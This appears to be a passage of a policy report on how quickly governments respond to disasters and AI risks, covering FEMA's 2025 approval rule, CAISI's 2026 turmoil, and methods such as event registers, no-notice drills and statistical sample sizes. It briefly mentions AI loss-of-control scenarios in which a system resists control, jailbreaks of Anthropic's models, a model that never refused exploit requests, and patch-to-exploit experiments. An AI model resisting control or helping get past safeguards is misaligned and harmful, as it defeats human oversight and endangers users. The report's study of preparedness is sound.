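The rule did not cause the whole 72-hour delay. FEMA would have needed some time to receive requests and choose teams without it, and a fair estimate of the rule's effect would require the same interval for similar floods before June 2025. It is also unclear whether earlier teams would have saved many lives. The river rose within hours in the middle of the night, and Richardson said that search teams had to reach Texas to recover bodies. The delays probably did more harm to survivors who could not get through to the call centre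 than to the people who died in the flood.

### The replies and the official findings

Noem defended the rule before the House Judiciary Committee on 4 March 2026. She said she reviewed contracts, because she had found fraud and waste in them, but did not review grants. She added that FEMA was paying out relief "twice as fast as it ever has in its history", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers criticize Kristi Noem over delayed FEMA decisions* (2026).

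On the same day, Democrats on the Senate's homeland security committee published a list of at least 1,034 spending items that the rule had delayed or left pending. The list came from an internal tracker that whistleblowers gave them. Both statements can be true, because an agency can pay most claims faster than before while some wait for months, and an average of completed payments leaves out those still waiting. Without the total number of items that needed approval, the count of 1,034 does not show how common delays were. The Democrats also had an interest in a large figure.

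Staff adapted to the rule, as anyone who sets a threshold should expect. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the number of the department's contracts priced at exactly $99,999 rose sharply after June. If managers split one purchase into several to avoid review, the rule produced more paperwork and less scrutiny, and the tracker did not record those purchases.

One grant shows how hard it can be to find the source of a delay. Kevin Kiley, a Republican congressman from California, told Noem that a $2.5 million grant to reduce fire risk in his district had waited for her signature since the previous June. Noem replied that FEMA must be holding it up, not her office. A log of when each office received the application would have shown who had it. African health ministries keep roughly that kind of record for outbreaks.

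Inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within, have since published findings on related matters, though not on FEMA's deployment to Texas. The Commerce Department's audit found that Weather Service forecasters gave the area around Hunt about 106 minutes' warning before the river reached flood stage, but gave Kerrville, less than ten miles downstream, only 26. The service's goal was 65 minutes. The two warnings averaged 66 minutes, which met the goal even though Kerrville got less than half the intended warning. The auditors criticised the service for averaging across a region and recommended reporting each location separately. They also confirmed that the local office had significant vacancies, but its staff said these had not affected the response.

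In August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that auditors could not establish how often FEMA crews had skipped homes with pro-Trump signs after Hurricane Milton in 2024, because FEMA had lost the system that held the crews' records. The contract for the system ended in September 2025, when Noem did not act on FEMA's request to fund it. Blaze Media's *DHS investigation confirms FEMA left Trump supporters to fend for themselves* (2026) quotes the finding. FEMA was also partly responsible, since the auditors had asked for the data in March 2025 and the agency had not supplied it before the system shut down. An unnamed source told Blaze Media that FEMA still has the data, but cannot search it without a new system.

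By then Noem had left office, Richardson had resigned in December 2025, and the Trump administration was planning to restructure the agency. Anyone comparing FEMA's response in Texas with its response to the next flood would be timing the work of different leaders and perhaps a different organisation.

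## How CAISI lost directors, publications and influence in 2026

CAISI kept its annual budget and much of its technical staff in 2026, but it lost two directors and the White House restricted what it could publish. Officials also appear to have made little use of its tests in the year's most drastic decision about an AI model. Something similar happened at FEMA in the summer of 2025, when rescuers kept their jobs but a new approval rule left some of them waiting.

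### Three directors in four months

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director |
| 5 May | CAISI, now under Chris Fall, announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Later in May | The Commerce Department takes its account of those agreements off its website |
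| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on classified testing of advanced models |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports that officials have told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
| 20 July | News of Fall's resignation breaks, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, takes over as acting director |
| By 16 October | CAISI becomes CAISSI |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that officials have asked CAISI to report informally to the White House |

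Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and said the department gave no reason for changing its website. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described Fall as the newly announced director at the time of the May agreements. He held the post for about three months. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*, reported that he was replaced by Raman, who now had to run both CAISI and its parent agency.

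It is unclear whether Fall left by choice. On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about CAISI's leadership (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He wrote that Fall had resigned, but also referred to public reporting that the White House had ousted him. Khanna expected a nomination for a permanent director to take several more weeks. On 8 November, 111 days after news of the resignation, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the post was still open.

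The vacancy did not visibly slow testing. CAISI and UK AISI posted their assessment of Kimi K3 three days after the news about Fall, and CAISI took about as long to assess GLM-5.3 under Raman as it had to assess GLM-5.2 under Fall. Engineers can finish tests without a permanent director, but someone still has to explain the results to cabinet members who may not want to hear them, and an acting director who also runs another agency probably has less time for that.

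### What stopped in June

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described the instruction as a pause in public reports while the administration carried out the June executive order. In that order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. Those three agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is not one of the three.

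CAISI continued to publish several kinds of work, so the Associated Press's November report that it had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

| Kind of work | Last public example before the instruction | Public examples afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of American models under agreements with developers | Joint evaluations with UK AISI, from before June 2025 | None known |
| Tests of Chinese models | V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Kimi K3 on 23 July, GLM-5.3 on 17 September |
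| Tests of censorship in Chinese models | Kimi K2 Thinking, 12 December 2025 | Missing from both July assessments |
| Guidance for developers and testers | Papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release | Incident practices on 16 October, a draft on uplift on 24 November |

CAISI stopped releasing its various publications at different times, mostly before June 2026. In early June 2026, NIST still listed two joint pre-release evaluations with UK AISI among CAISI's work, but both dated from before June 2025, when CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute. The public had therefore gone at least a year without a CAISI report on an unreleased American model before anyone ordered a halt.

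CAISI also stopped publishing censorship results before June. Khanna complained about this change, which came although America's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish such results where appropriate. CAISI left them out of its V4 Pro assessment on 1 May, more than five weeks before the Wall Street Journal's report. The June instruction therefore cannot explain that omission, although CAISI may have received an earlier instruction.

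CAISI published no assessments of Chinese models between 1 May and 17 July, a gap of 77 days. The two previous gaps were 73 and 140 days, so an outsider who saw only the publication dates would not have noticed anything unusual. CAISI then published three assessments in the 100 days after the instruction became public, compared with three in the 252 days before it. Six documents are too few to estimate a rate, but they do not show a lasting halt.

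Officials may have lifted the pause for Chinese models by mid-July, approved each assessment separately, or never meant the pause to cover them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, evidently thought it might apply to them. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes his letter of 30 June, in which he praised CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek and asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. Seventeen days later, CAISI published its first assessment of a Chinese model since the pause began. The timing doesn't show whether the letter had any influence, and CAISI had finished the tests by 8 July.

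CAISI continued to publish guidance on testing methods. On 24 November it published a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. Uplift is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) came out on 2 November, 172 days after the workshop it described. Such documents show that staff are still working but contain no dated finding about a particular model.

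Some test results also reached the public through a partner. In October, when many people thought CAISI had gone silent, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark that CAISI had worked on. Scale AI had already run about 30 frontier models on it, FedScoop reported. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

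### The arguments for secrecy and for closeness

The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. The best evidence of its reasons is Trump's June order, which treated the cyber skills of advanced models as a national security matter to be tested in secret. The secrecy is understandable, because a detailed public account of which networks a model can break into might help an attacker choose a model, and it would show foreign governments what American companies can do.

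Budd accepted part of this argument. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries could steal American technology or corrupt models with malicious instructions and poisoned training data. He still wanted CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its findings and companies use them to avoid unsafe Chinese products.

There are strong reasons to keep test questions secret, but an agency can still publish the scores. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST testbed, launched in July, that evaluates models on data kept from their developers. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's success rates without giving readers the means to repeat its attacks.

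The reports CAISI continued to publish also fit the security argument poorly. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, so CAISI's July finding that it never refused step-by-step requests to build exploits was at least as useful to an attacker as a report on a closed American model would have been. Officials may have judged that warning American buyers was worth the risk. They may also have been more willing to publish the weaknesses of Chinese products than of American ones. Either motive would have led to the same publications.

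Secrecy and closeness to the White House are separate changes, and closeness could help CAISI. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the office had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people who welcome the move think it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. A CAISI finding normally goes to the leadership of NIST, then to the Commerce Department, then to the president's advisers. Briefing those advisers directly could shorten the decision interval, even if testing were no faster.

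Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute chose a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. Transformer judged that UK AISI had more influence across government than CAISI, although neither body can regulate. UK AISI also published its results, so a testing body can publish and still have influence.

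Critics fear that the White House could tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would shape policy. CAISI's closeness to the White House is most useful when advisers want an honest answer quickly, but it is most dangerous when they have already chosen the answer they want. A written rule on who receives each finding and by when would help, because an inspector could then check whether anyone had held a finding back.

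### How small CAISI's budget is

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ by half. The difference is almost entirely a matter of whether to count a loan.

| | Associated Press | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's funding for the year | $10 million | About $15 million |
| Money from Congress | $10 million | $10 million |
| Half of a two-year, $10 million government loan | Apparently left out | $5 million |
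| UK AISI's budget compared with CAISI's | About eight times | Almost six times |
| UK AISI's budget, by multiplication | About $80 million | Just under $90 million |

The two accounts roughly agree on UK AISI's budget. By Transformer's count, UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and spends less than twice as much per employee, so its advantage is mostly in staff numbers.

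The loan covers two years, after which CAISI's funding returns to $10 million unless Congress adds to it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would raise the figure to $20 million and write CAISI's duties into law. Some members wanted more, but a rule tied to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee blocked their amendments. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, more than UK AISI appears to receive, but that bill had little chance of passing in that Congress.

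The extra $5 million matters much less than whether officials use CAISI's results. If officials would make the same decision on the same day without those results, doubling the budget would save no time. Transformer similarly noted that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

### The June order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly available version with more safeguards, on 9 June. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, dates the government's order to take both offline to about 12 June, three days after the release. Officials cited a claimed jailbreak. The government lifted the order about 18 days later, on 30 June. Accounts of the order's scope differ. Transformer called it an export control, which would restrict foreign users, while CEPS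 wrote that both models went offline worldwide.

A three-day response is about as fast as any government's response to an AI model in 2026. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and its parent department issued the order, so the dates alone suggest that the tests sped up the decision.

Transformer cited Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list included the treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director and several presidential aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but he didn't hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials until the following Monday, three days after the order if it came on Friday 12 June.

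Speed alone says little about cause, and Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should shift a belief, gives a sense of how little. Let *a* be the chance of a decision within three days if CAISI's tests drove it, and *b* the chance of an equally quick decision if they did not. Seeing the quick decision multiplies the odds that the tests drove it by

*a* / *b*

Suppose *a* is 80%, and *b* is 60% because presidential advisers alarmed by a jailbreak can act quickly without any test results. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then move only from 50% to 57%. The reports about who took part should shift the estimate much further in the opposite direction. Speed would be good evidence only if *b* were low, as it would be if officials had always taken weeks over similar decisions. No such record existed, and Sy and Hudgins called the move unprecedented in *Anthropic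 disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

CAISI may have had more influence on the reversal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Someone also had to judge whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials had feared, and Fall's meetings may have helped. If the order was a false alarm, a good test could have shortened the 18 days, even though it had no effect on the three days. The public record does not show whether a test did so, or whether the jailbreak justified the order.

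The government first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer described CAISI as only peripherally involved in that decision too.

### What silence can and cannot show

A model with no public assessment should be counted as censored when measuring time to publication, but not when measuring time to testing if officials can finish an assessment and keep it private.

Let *F* be the share of models that an agency assesses within a given time, and *s* the share of its assessments that it publishes. If it publishes immediately, and publishes fast and slow assessments equally often, the share of models with a public assessment by then is

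*s* × *F*

Two very different agencies can produce the same figure.

| | Fast but secretive agency | Slow but open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Models assessed within 30 days | 90% | 30% |
| Assessments published | 30% | 90% |
| Models with a public assessment within 30 days | 27% | 27% |

Outsiders see only the last row, so they cannot tell the agencies apart without separate information about *s*. NIST announced a total of more than 40 evaluations in May, which allows a rough estimate. If the two joint reports with UK AISI were the only ones CAISI had published, *s* was at most 5% even before the June instruction. At that level, the public would see no sign of at least 95% of such evaluations, however quickly staff completed them.

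Supporters also cannot treat CAISI's silence as proof that it works quickly in private. Secrecy hides evidence both for and against CAISI, so neither side can ask the public to assume that the missing cases support its view.

When results are secret, outsiders can still count the total time from a release to a public action, as with the three days in June, because release dates and government orders are usually public. They can't measure how long detection and assessment each took. They can also look for effects in documents that developers publish. According to Transformer, the OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities credit CAISI with none.

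Even that comparison does not prove that CAISI contributed less. CAISI often tests models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it would find fewer flaws in the safeguards than testers who attack the finished product. It may also have reported findings that the developers left out. The lack of credits is a reason to suspect that CAISI contributed less, but it does not measure how quickly CAISI worked.

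Leaks are a worse guide because they are selective. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's role in June came from unnamed sources, and people who lose an argument have more reason to call a reporter than people whose test settled one. Press reports will therefore tend to overrepresent cases in which officials ignored CAISI. Some reporting also gets the dates wrong. The Associated Press wrote that Congress started asking about the missing reports in August, but Budd had sent his letter on 30 June.

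Dates are usually much less sensitive than test results. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that CAISI received a model on a Monday and finished testing it 12 days later, especially if CAISI publishes those dates only after the developer has released the model. The administration could therefore keep every score classified and still let outsiders see how long the testing took. An inspector general with the right clearance could check the dates against the original records.

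In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, in which Transformer had expected CAISI to play an important part. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it set testers a deadline.

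## How to measure the response times of AI governance bodies

Researchers have published several plans for handling an AI emergency since 2025, but few cover how to time the response. To find out whether standing capacity saves time, an evaluator would need a list of events that nobody can edit afterwards, dates for each event, a way to compare the work done, and a check on whether quick responses were right.

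### What emergency plans include about time

Most of the plans concern loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at great cost, or not at all. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, recommended regular exercises and containment measures that developers can apply quickly. RAND's published summary gives no number of hours or days for either. The report also found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and without them nobody can say when to start measuring the response time.

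*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes containing accidents with automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls too fast. For a system that resists control, it proposes a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, up to shutting down power grids. The framework leaves out detection and verification, so an evaluator who followed it would time only the end of a response and miss detection, which alone took up to 54 days in the Medicare breach.

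Other proposals would at least make response times easier to measure. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define incidents in advance, promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, and then tighten their security. An agreed definition would settle when to start timing. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers policymakers tools for increasing readiness, and Gruetzemacher considered its plan more specific than earlier ones. In China, a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, about nine months after the first draft, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

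*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring timing. It lists 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as the ability to contain a model that is already in use, and describes 28 scenarios. For each pairing of capability and scenario, a rater judges whether a government that had not prepared could improvise the capability in the time the scenario allows. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and concluded that a government could improvise only one. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so having half of them would be no better than having none.

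Mengesha and colleagues described these results as illustrative, since at most two people rated each item. The ratings are also guesses about speed, so they could be wrong. For example, a rater might assume that officials could order a cloud company to shut down a model within two days, when a drill would show that finding the legal power to do so takes nine. Timing a few of the 13 would show how far to trust the ratings of the rest.

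Government exercises have come closer to real behaviour but have not produced public timings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as a cabinet while criminals used a fictional, state-backed model for cyberattacks. Because there was no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk because they had no testers of their own. RAND's summary does not report how long the debates lasted, although a note-taker could easily have timed them.

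*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a similar exercise with a simulated US National Security Council. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises in 2025 about a loss of control at an AI company. It concluded from them, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, that monitoring and response lag well behind what models can do. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has a chapter on response capacity that "exists on paper only". It is hard to tell which governments this describes without timing their responses.

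### A register of events

The register should list every event that calls for a response, whether or not it gets one. Someone outside the testing body, such as a national auditor, should publish the rule for what gets listed, add each event within a week and never delete one. For models, the rule could cover every open-weight release within five points of the top-scoring model on a named public index, and every closed model whose developer restricts access for safety reasons. For incidents, it could use the definitions of control incident and near miss that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026.

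A badly written rule misses events without anybody noticing. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention and tests them on ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert and three were discarded. The discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a failure to pass on a credible warning. A register should keep discarded cases because they may still deserve a national response.

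Three of the weaknesses that Gomez and colleagues found in existing rules would also distort a register. One is that many rules apply only after harm has occurred, but a developer whose model has helped someone plan a weapon may never learn what happened next. The register should therefore measure response time from when the model gives the help.

Rules that consider incidents one at a time also miss harms that add up. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised fake images an hour, each of which might have rated as a moderate harm on its own. A register can treat events with the same root cause as one entry, dated from the earliest event. The four Australian cases that OpenAI's review found would then count once.

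Some harms have no starting date. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Fraud against banks is similarly constant, so banks act when losses exceed a level set in advance. A register could measure response time from the day a harm exceeds such a level.

Each entry also needs a severity rating, since response times for minor and major incidents should not be averaged together. The scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* runs up to level 5, at which control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work. Its middle levels depend on how many incidents have occurred across different products, so an evaluator would have to rewrite them to rate individual incidents.

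The entry rule will go out of date. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government used to plan for national emergencies in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that the list kept shaping planning long after the threats had changed. The auditor should revise the rule on fixed dates and apply each revision only to later events, so that nobody can remove an embarrassing case by redefining it.

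### Dates, scope and a later check

For each event, the auditor records these dates:

| Date | How to fix it |
|---|---|
| Possible clock starts | First internal use, announcement, public release and release of the weights, each recorded separately |
| Detection | The first record of the event in any government system, even if nobody acted on it |
| Access | The day testers could first run the model |
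| Assessment complete | The day testers stopped changing their findings |
| Delivery | The day an official with authority to act received the findings |
| Decision | The day that official chose to act, or recorded a choice not to |
| Action complete | The day responders finished the last item on a list written beforehand |
| Publication | The day the public could read the findings |

Each date needs a note on its source, as in the African outbreak records, and a range if it is uncertain. Recording the dates of access and assessment separately shows whether a developer or the testers caused a delay. Delivery and publication also need separate dates so that a body that works in secret can be measured fairly.

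At the end of each year, every event in the register has been assessed, declined or left waiting. A testing body may have good reason to decline to assess a weak model, but it should record that decision when it makes it. Suppose the register has 20 events, and the body assesses nine within 30 days and four later, declines five and leaves two waiting. It has assessed 45% of the events within 30 days. Excluding the five it declined would raise that share to 60%.

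Speed is comparable only between responses of similar scope. An evaluator could write a list of questions that an assessment should answer:

1. Can the model carry out cyberattacks?
2. Can it help someone make biological or chemical weapons?
3. How does its general ability compare with that of named models?
4. Do its safeguards hold against people trying to get past them?
5. Can attackers hijack agents built on it?

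CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro answers two of the questions on this list. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 answers one and part of another, because it looked at safeguards only for cyber tasks. But UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's cyber skill more deeply, using a simulated network attack as well as a benchmark, while CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result on a single cyber benchmark from part of that benchmark. The score should therefore include a mark for depth on each question as well as the number of questions answered. Two people who do not know how long the work took should assign the marks separately. The evaluator can then report the time to the first adequate answer on each question, so that a body does not appear faster because it answered fewer questions.

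To check whether each quick assessment was right, a different team should repeat its main tests six months later, with more time, and compare the results with the original claims. The auditor must save the first version of the assessment, because agencies revise their pages. For example, CAISI updated its Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August, 20 days after posting it.

The original claims also have to be specific enough that a repeat test could contradict them. For example, Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target, the most severe stage of an attack, in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so two successes in a repeat of the test would not contradict the finding, but ten would.

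A few successful checks are weak evidence that a body's findings are accurate. If six out of six findings hold up, the true error rate could still be as high as 39%. Agreement from a second body is also weaker evidence if the two bodies share tools, as CAISI and UK AISI do.

### How many events are enough

Most response times are short and a few are very long, so statisticians usually compare their logarithms. On that scale, a fall from 60 days to 30 is the same size as a fall from ten to five, and both equal ln 2, or about 0.69. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the logarithms, which measures how widely the times vary. To detect a halving, an evaluator needs this many events in each group, such as before and after a testing body opened:

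*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / (ln 2)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real halving. If the typical response takes 30 days, the sums come out as follows:

| *σ* | Range of about two thirds of response times | Events needed in each group | Years to collect both groups at six events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
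| 1 | 11 to 82 days | 33 | 11 |
| 0.65 | 16 to 57 days | 14 | Almost 5 |
| 0.5 | 18 to 49 days | 9 | 3 |

The middle row uses the spread of CAISI's six public delays from V3.1 to GLM-5.3. Without Kimi K3, the spread falls to 0.12, and the formula gives a required sample of one event per group. That result is absurd and shows that six reports are too few to estimate the spread, let alone a change in the average.

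With five events in each group and a *σ* of 1, an evaluator would have less than a one in five chance of detecting a halving of response times. The change would have to be about sevenfold to be reasonably sure of showing up, or nearly threefold if *σ* were 0.5. So if a comparison of a few reports finds no significant change, that is not evidence that the institution made no difference. A few reports can still show which step took longest in each case and whether a body ever met a stated deadline.

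An evaluator who includes events still awaiting a response as censored cases needs about 66 completed responses in total to detect a doubling of the daily chance of a response. The waiting events add little statistical power.

The easiest way to reduce the number of events needed is to reduce the spread in response times, *σ*. Halving *σ* cuts the number needed by three quarters, so it helps to compare only events of similar type, severity and scope. But narrower groups also contain fewer events.

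### A no-notice drill for evaluators

Drills can create events to measure more often than AI companies do. An outside organiser would give the testing body a model it has never seen, on a day its staff do not know in advance. The organiser could train an open-weight model to have a particular weakness or skill, such as exploiting flaws in software that the organiser invented, a skill that would be useless to a real attacker. The organiser would then know what the testing body should find, which nobody knows when a real model appears.

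The organiser picks four random dates a year, including weekends, and sends the model to the address that developers normally use. Timing starts when the organiser sends the message, so the response time includes any time the message sits unread. Timing stops when a named official receives a report that answers the five questions above, gives the testers' level of confidence and recommends what to do. If no report arrives within 30 days, the organiser records the drill as censored. Two independent markers then score the answers.

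The organiser can use the same drill to estimate *T₀*, the response time without the institution. On the day the testing body receives the model, the organiser also gives it to a second team of equally skilled contractors, who have none of the body's private tests, earlier results or agreements. Because both teams test the same model, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the logarithm of the ratio between their times has a standard deviation of 0.5, about seven drills, which would take less than two years, would be enough to detect a halving of the response time.

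The contractors would probably be faster than a government starting from nothing, because they would already be hired and cleared. The drill would therefore understate the time standing capacity saves. The organiser could reduce this error by timing the recruitment as well.

Exercises like the European ones could also time decisions. The organiser would randomly give half of the groups an independent assessment of the fictional model and the other half only the developer's account, then record how long each group took to choose a measure. Three groups, as in the RAND exercises, would provide very little evidence, so the organiser would need many more sessions.

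Computing is a small part of the cost. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network, using the full limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Staff time costs far more. If eight people spend ten working days on each of four drills a year, the drills take 320 working days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. A body with 100 testers can manage that, but for one with 30 it is about 5% of the year's work, and a drill might delay the assessment of a real and dangerous model. The contractors would cost at least as much as the staff time, and preparing the models would also take skilled people.

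Testers would have several ways to game the drill:

| How the body could game it | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Recognise the drill and put everyone on it | Disguise it as a request from a real developer, and log which work staff postponed |
| Learn the date from a colleague | Let only two or three people outside the body know it |
| Send a vague report early | Mark the answers against the known truth, and report the time to a correct answer |
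| Prepare for the kind of model used last time | Change the planted skill each time |
| Count only the best results | Publish every drill, including those without a report |

Some of these countermeasures have drawbacks. A disguised request needs a developer's cooperation, and staff who discover too many false requests may start to doubt real ones. The body's director would have to consent to the programme, as American health directors did before RAND's test calls, so staff would know to expect a drill at some point in the year.

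### Countries that gain capacity or access at different times

Drills measure how testers perform under test conditions. To study responses to real events, an evaluator can use differences in when governments acquire testers and access. Australia launched its AI Safety Institute early in 2026, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, and the European Commission expects to finish a secure testing platform by the end of the year.

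An evaluator who times several countries' responses to the same events can use the difference-in-differences method. Suppose country A opens a testing body in March and country B opens one the following year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a model released in January | 60 days | 80 days |
| Response to a model released in June | 20 days | 60 days |
| June time as a share of January time | 33% | 75% |

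Country A's response time fell to 33% of its earlier level after it set up a testing body, while country B's fell to 75% without one. Dividing 33% by 75% gives 44%, so the new body cut country A's response time by about 56%, assuming nothing else affected the two countries differently. Using ratios instead of days keeps the slower country from dominating the result.

A country that already has a testing body is a poor baseline for one that has just gained one. The existing body may still be getting faster, which would make the newer one look less effective than it is. Comparing each country only with those that have not yet gained capacity avoids this problem. There are fewer such countries every year, so recording their response times has to start soon.

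A comparison of only a few countries can't give a statistically convincing result. One common test calculates how often the observed pattern would appear if countries had gained capacity in a random order. Three countries can gain capacity in only six orders, so even the most striking pattern would appear by chance one time in six. Four countries have 24 possible orders, which lowers that chance to just below 5%.

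The order was not random, however, because the first governments to set up testing bodies differed from the rest in other ways. Developers could remove this problem by giving institutes access in a random order. If a company plans to offer a new model to six institutes over six weeks, randomizing the order would take almost no extra effort and would show how much getting access earlier speeds up each institute's findings. Interruptions that a testing body did not cause are also useful. UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 while its staff and tests stayed the same, so its delay on that model would reflect access more than skill.

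### Fast enough for what?

A response that is twice as fast may still be too late. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, offers a way to judge this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The most capable models start out expensive and private, but the cost of matching a given ability then falls quickly. Toner calls the gap an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Let *L* be the time from the first closed model with a dangerous ability to the first open-weight model that matches it, and *T* the time from the same starting point until defenders have finished their work. The response is fast enough if

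*T* < *L*

Several estimates of *L* exist.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

For its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six months if the open model's score had to be higher than the closed model's and not just statistically close to it.

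The May figure is probably too short. Epoch AI noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and that closed labs sometimes do not release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also describes the gap as preparation time. The low end of its range comes from short cyber tasks and the high end from simulated networks, which UK AISI considered weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

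The lag changes over time, so a response time that was once adequate can become too slow. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. A government that needed five months to finish its repairs would have had at least a month to spare then, but could be a month late if the lag fell to four months. Planners should use the low end of the range, because a response timed to the average lag will be late about half the time.

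By this measure, UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview took between six and 48 days, or 5% to 40% of a four-month lag, and left defenders the rest of the buffer. CAISI's public tests of Chinese models mostly began after the weights were available, when the buffer for that level of skill had already ended. They are more useful for measuring *L*, which governments can use to estimate how long they will have next time.

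An open-weight release isn't always the right end point. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills. Anyone able to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards did not have to wait four months for an open-weight model. The window can also be much shorter at the last step of a repair, because software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Hospitals that install updates once a month could therefore be exposed even if the government warned them in time.

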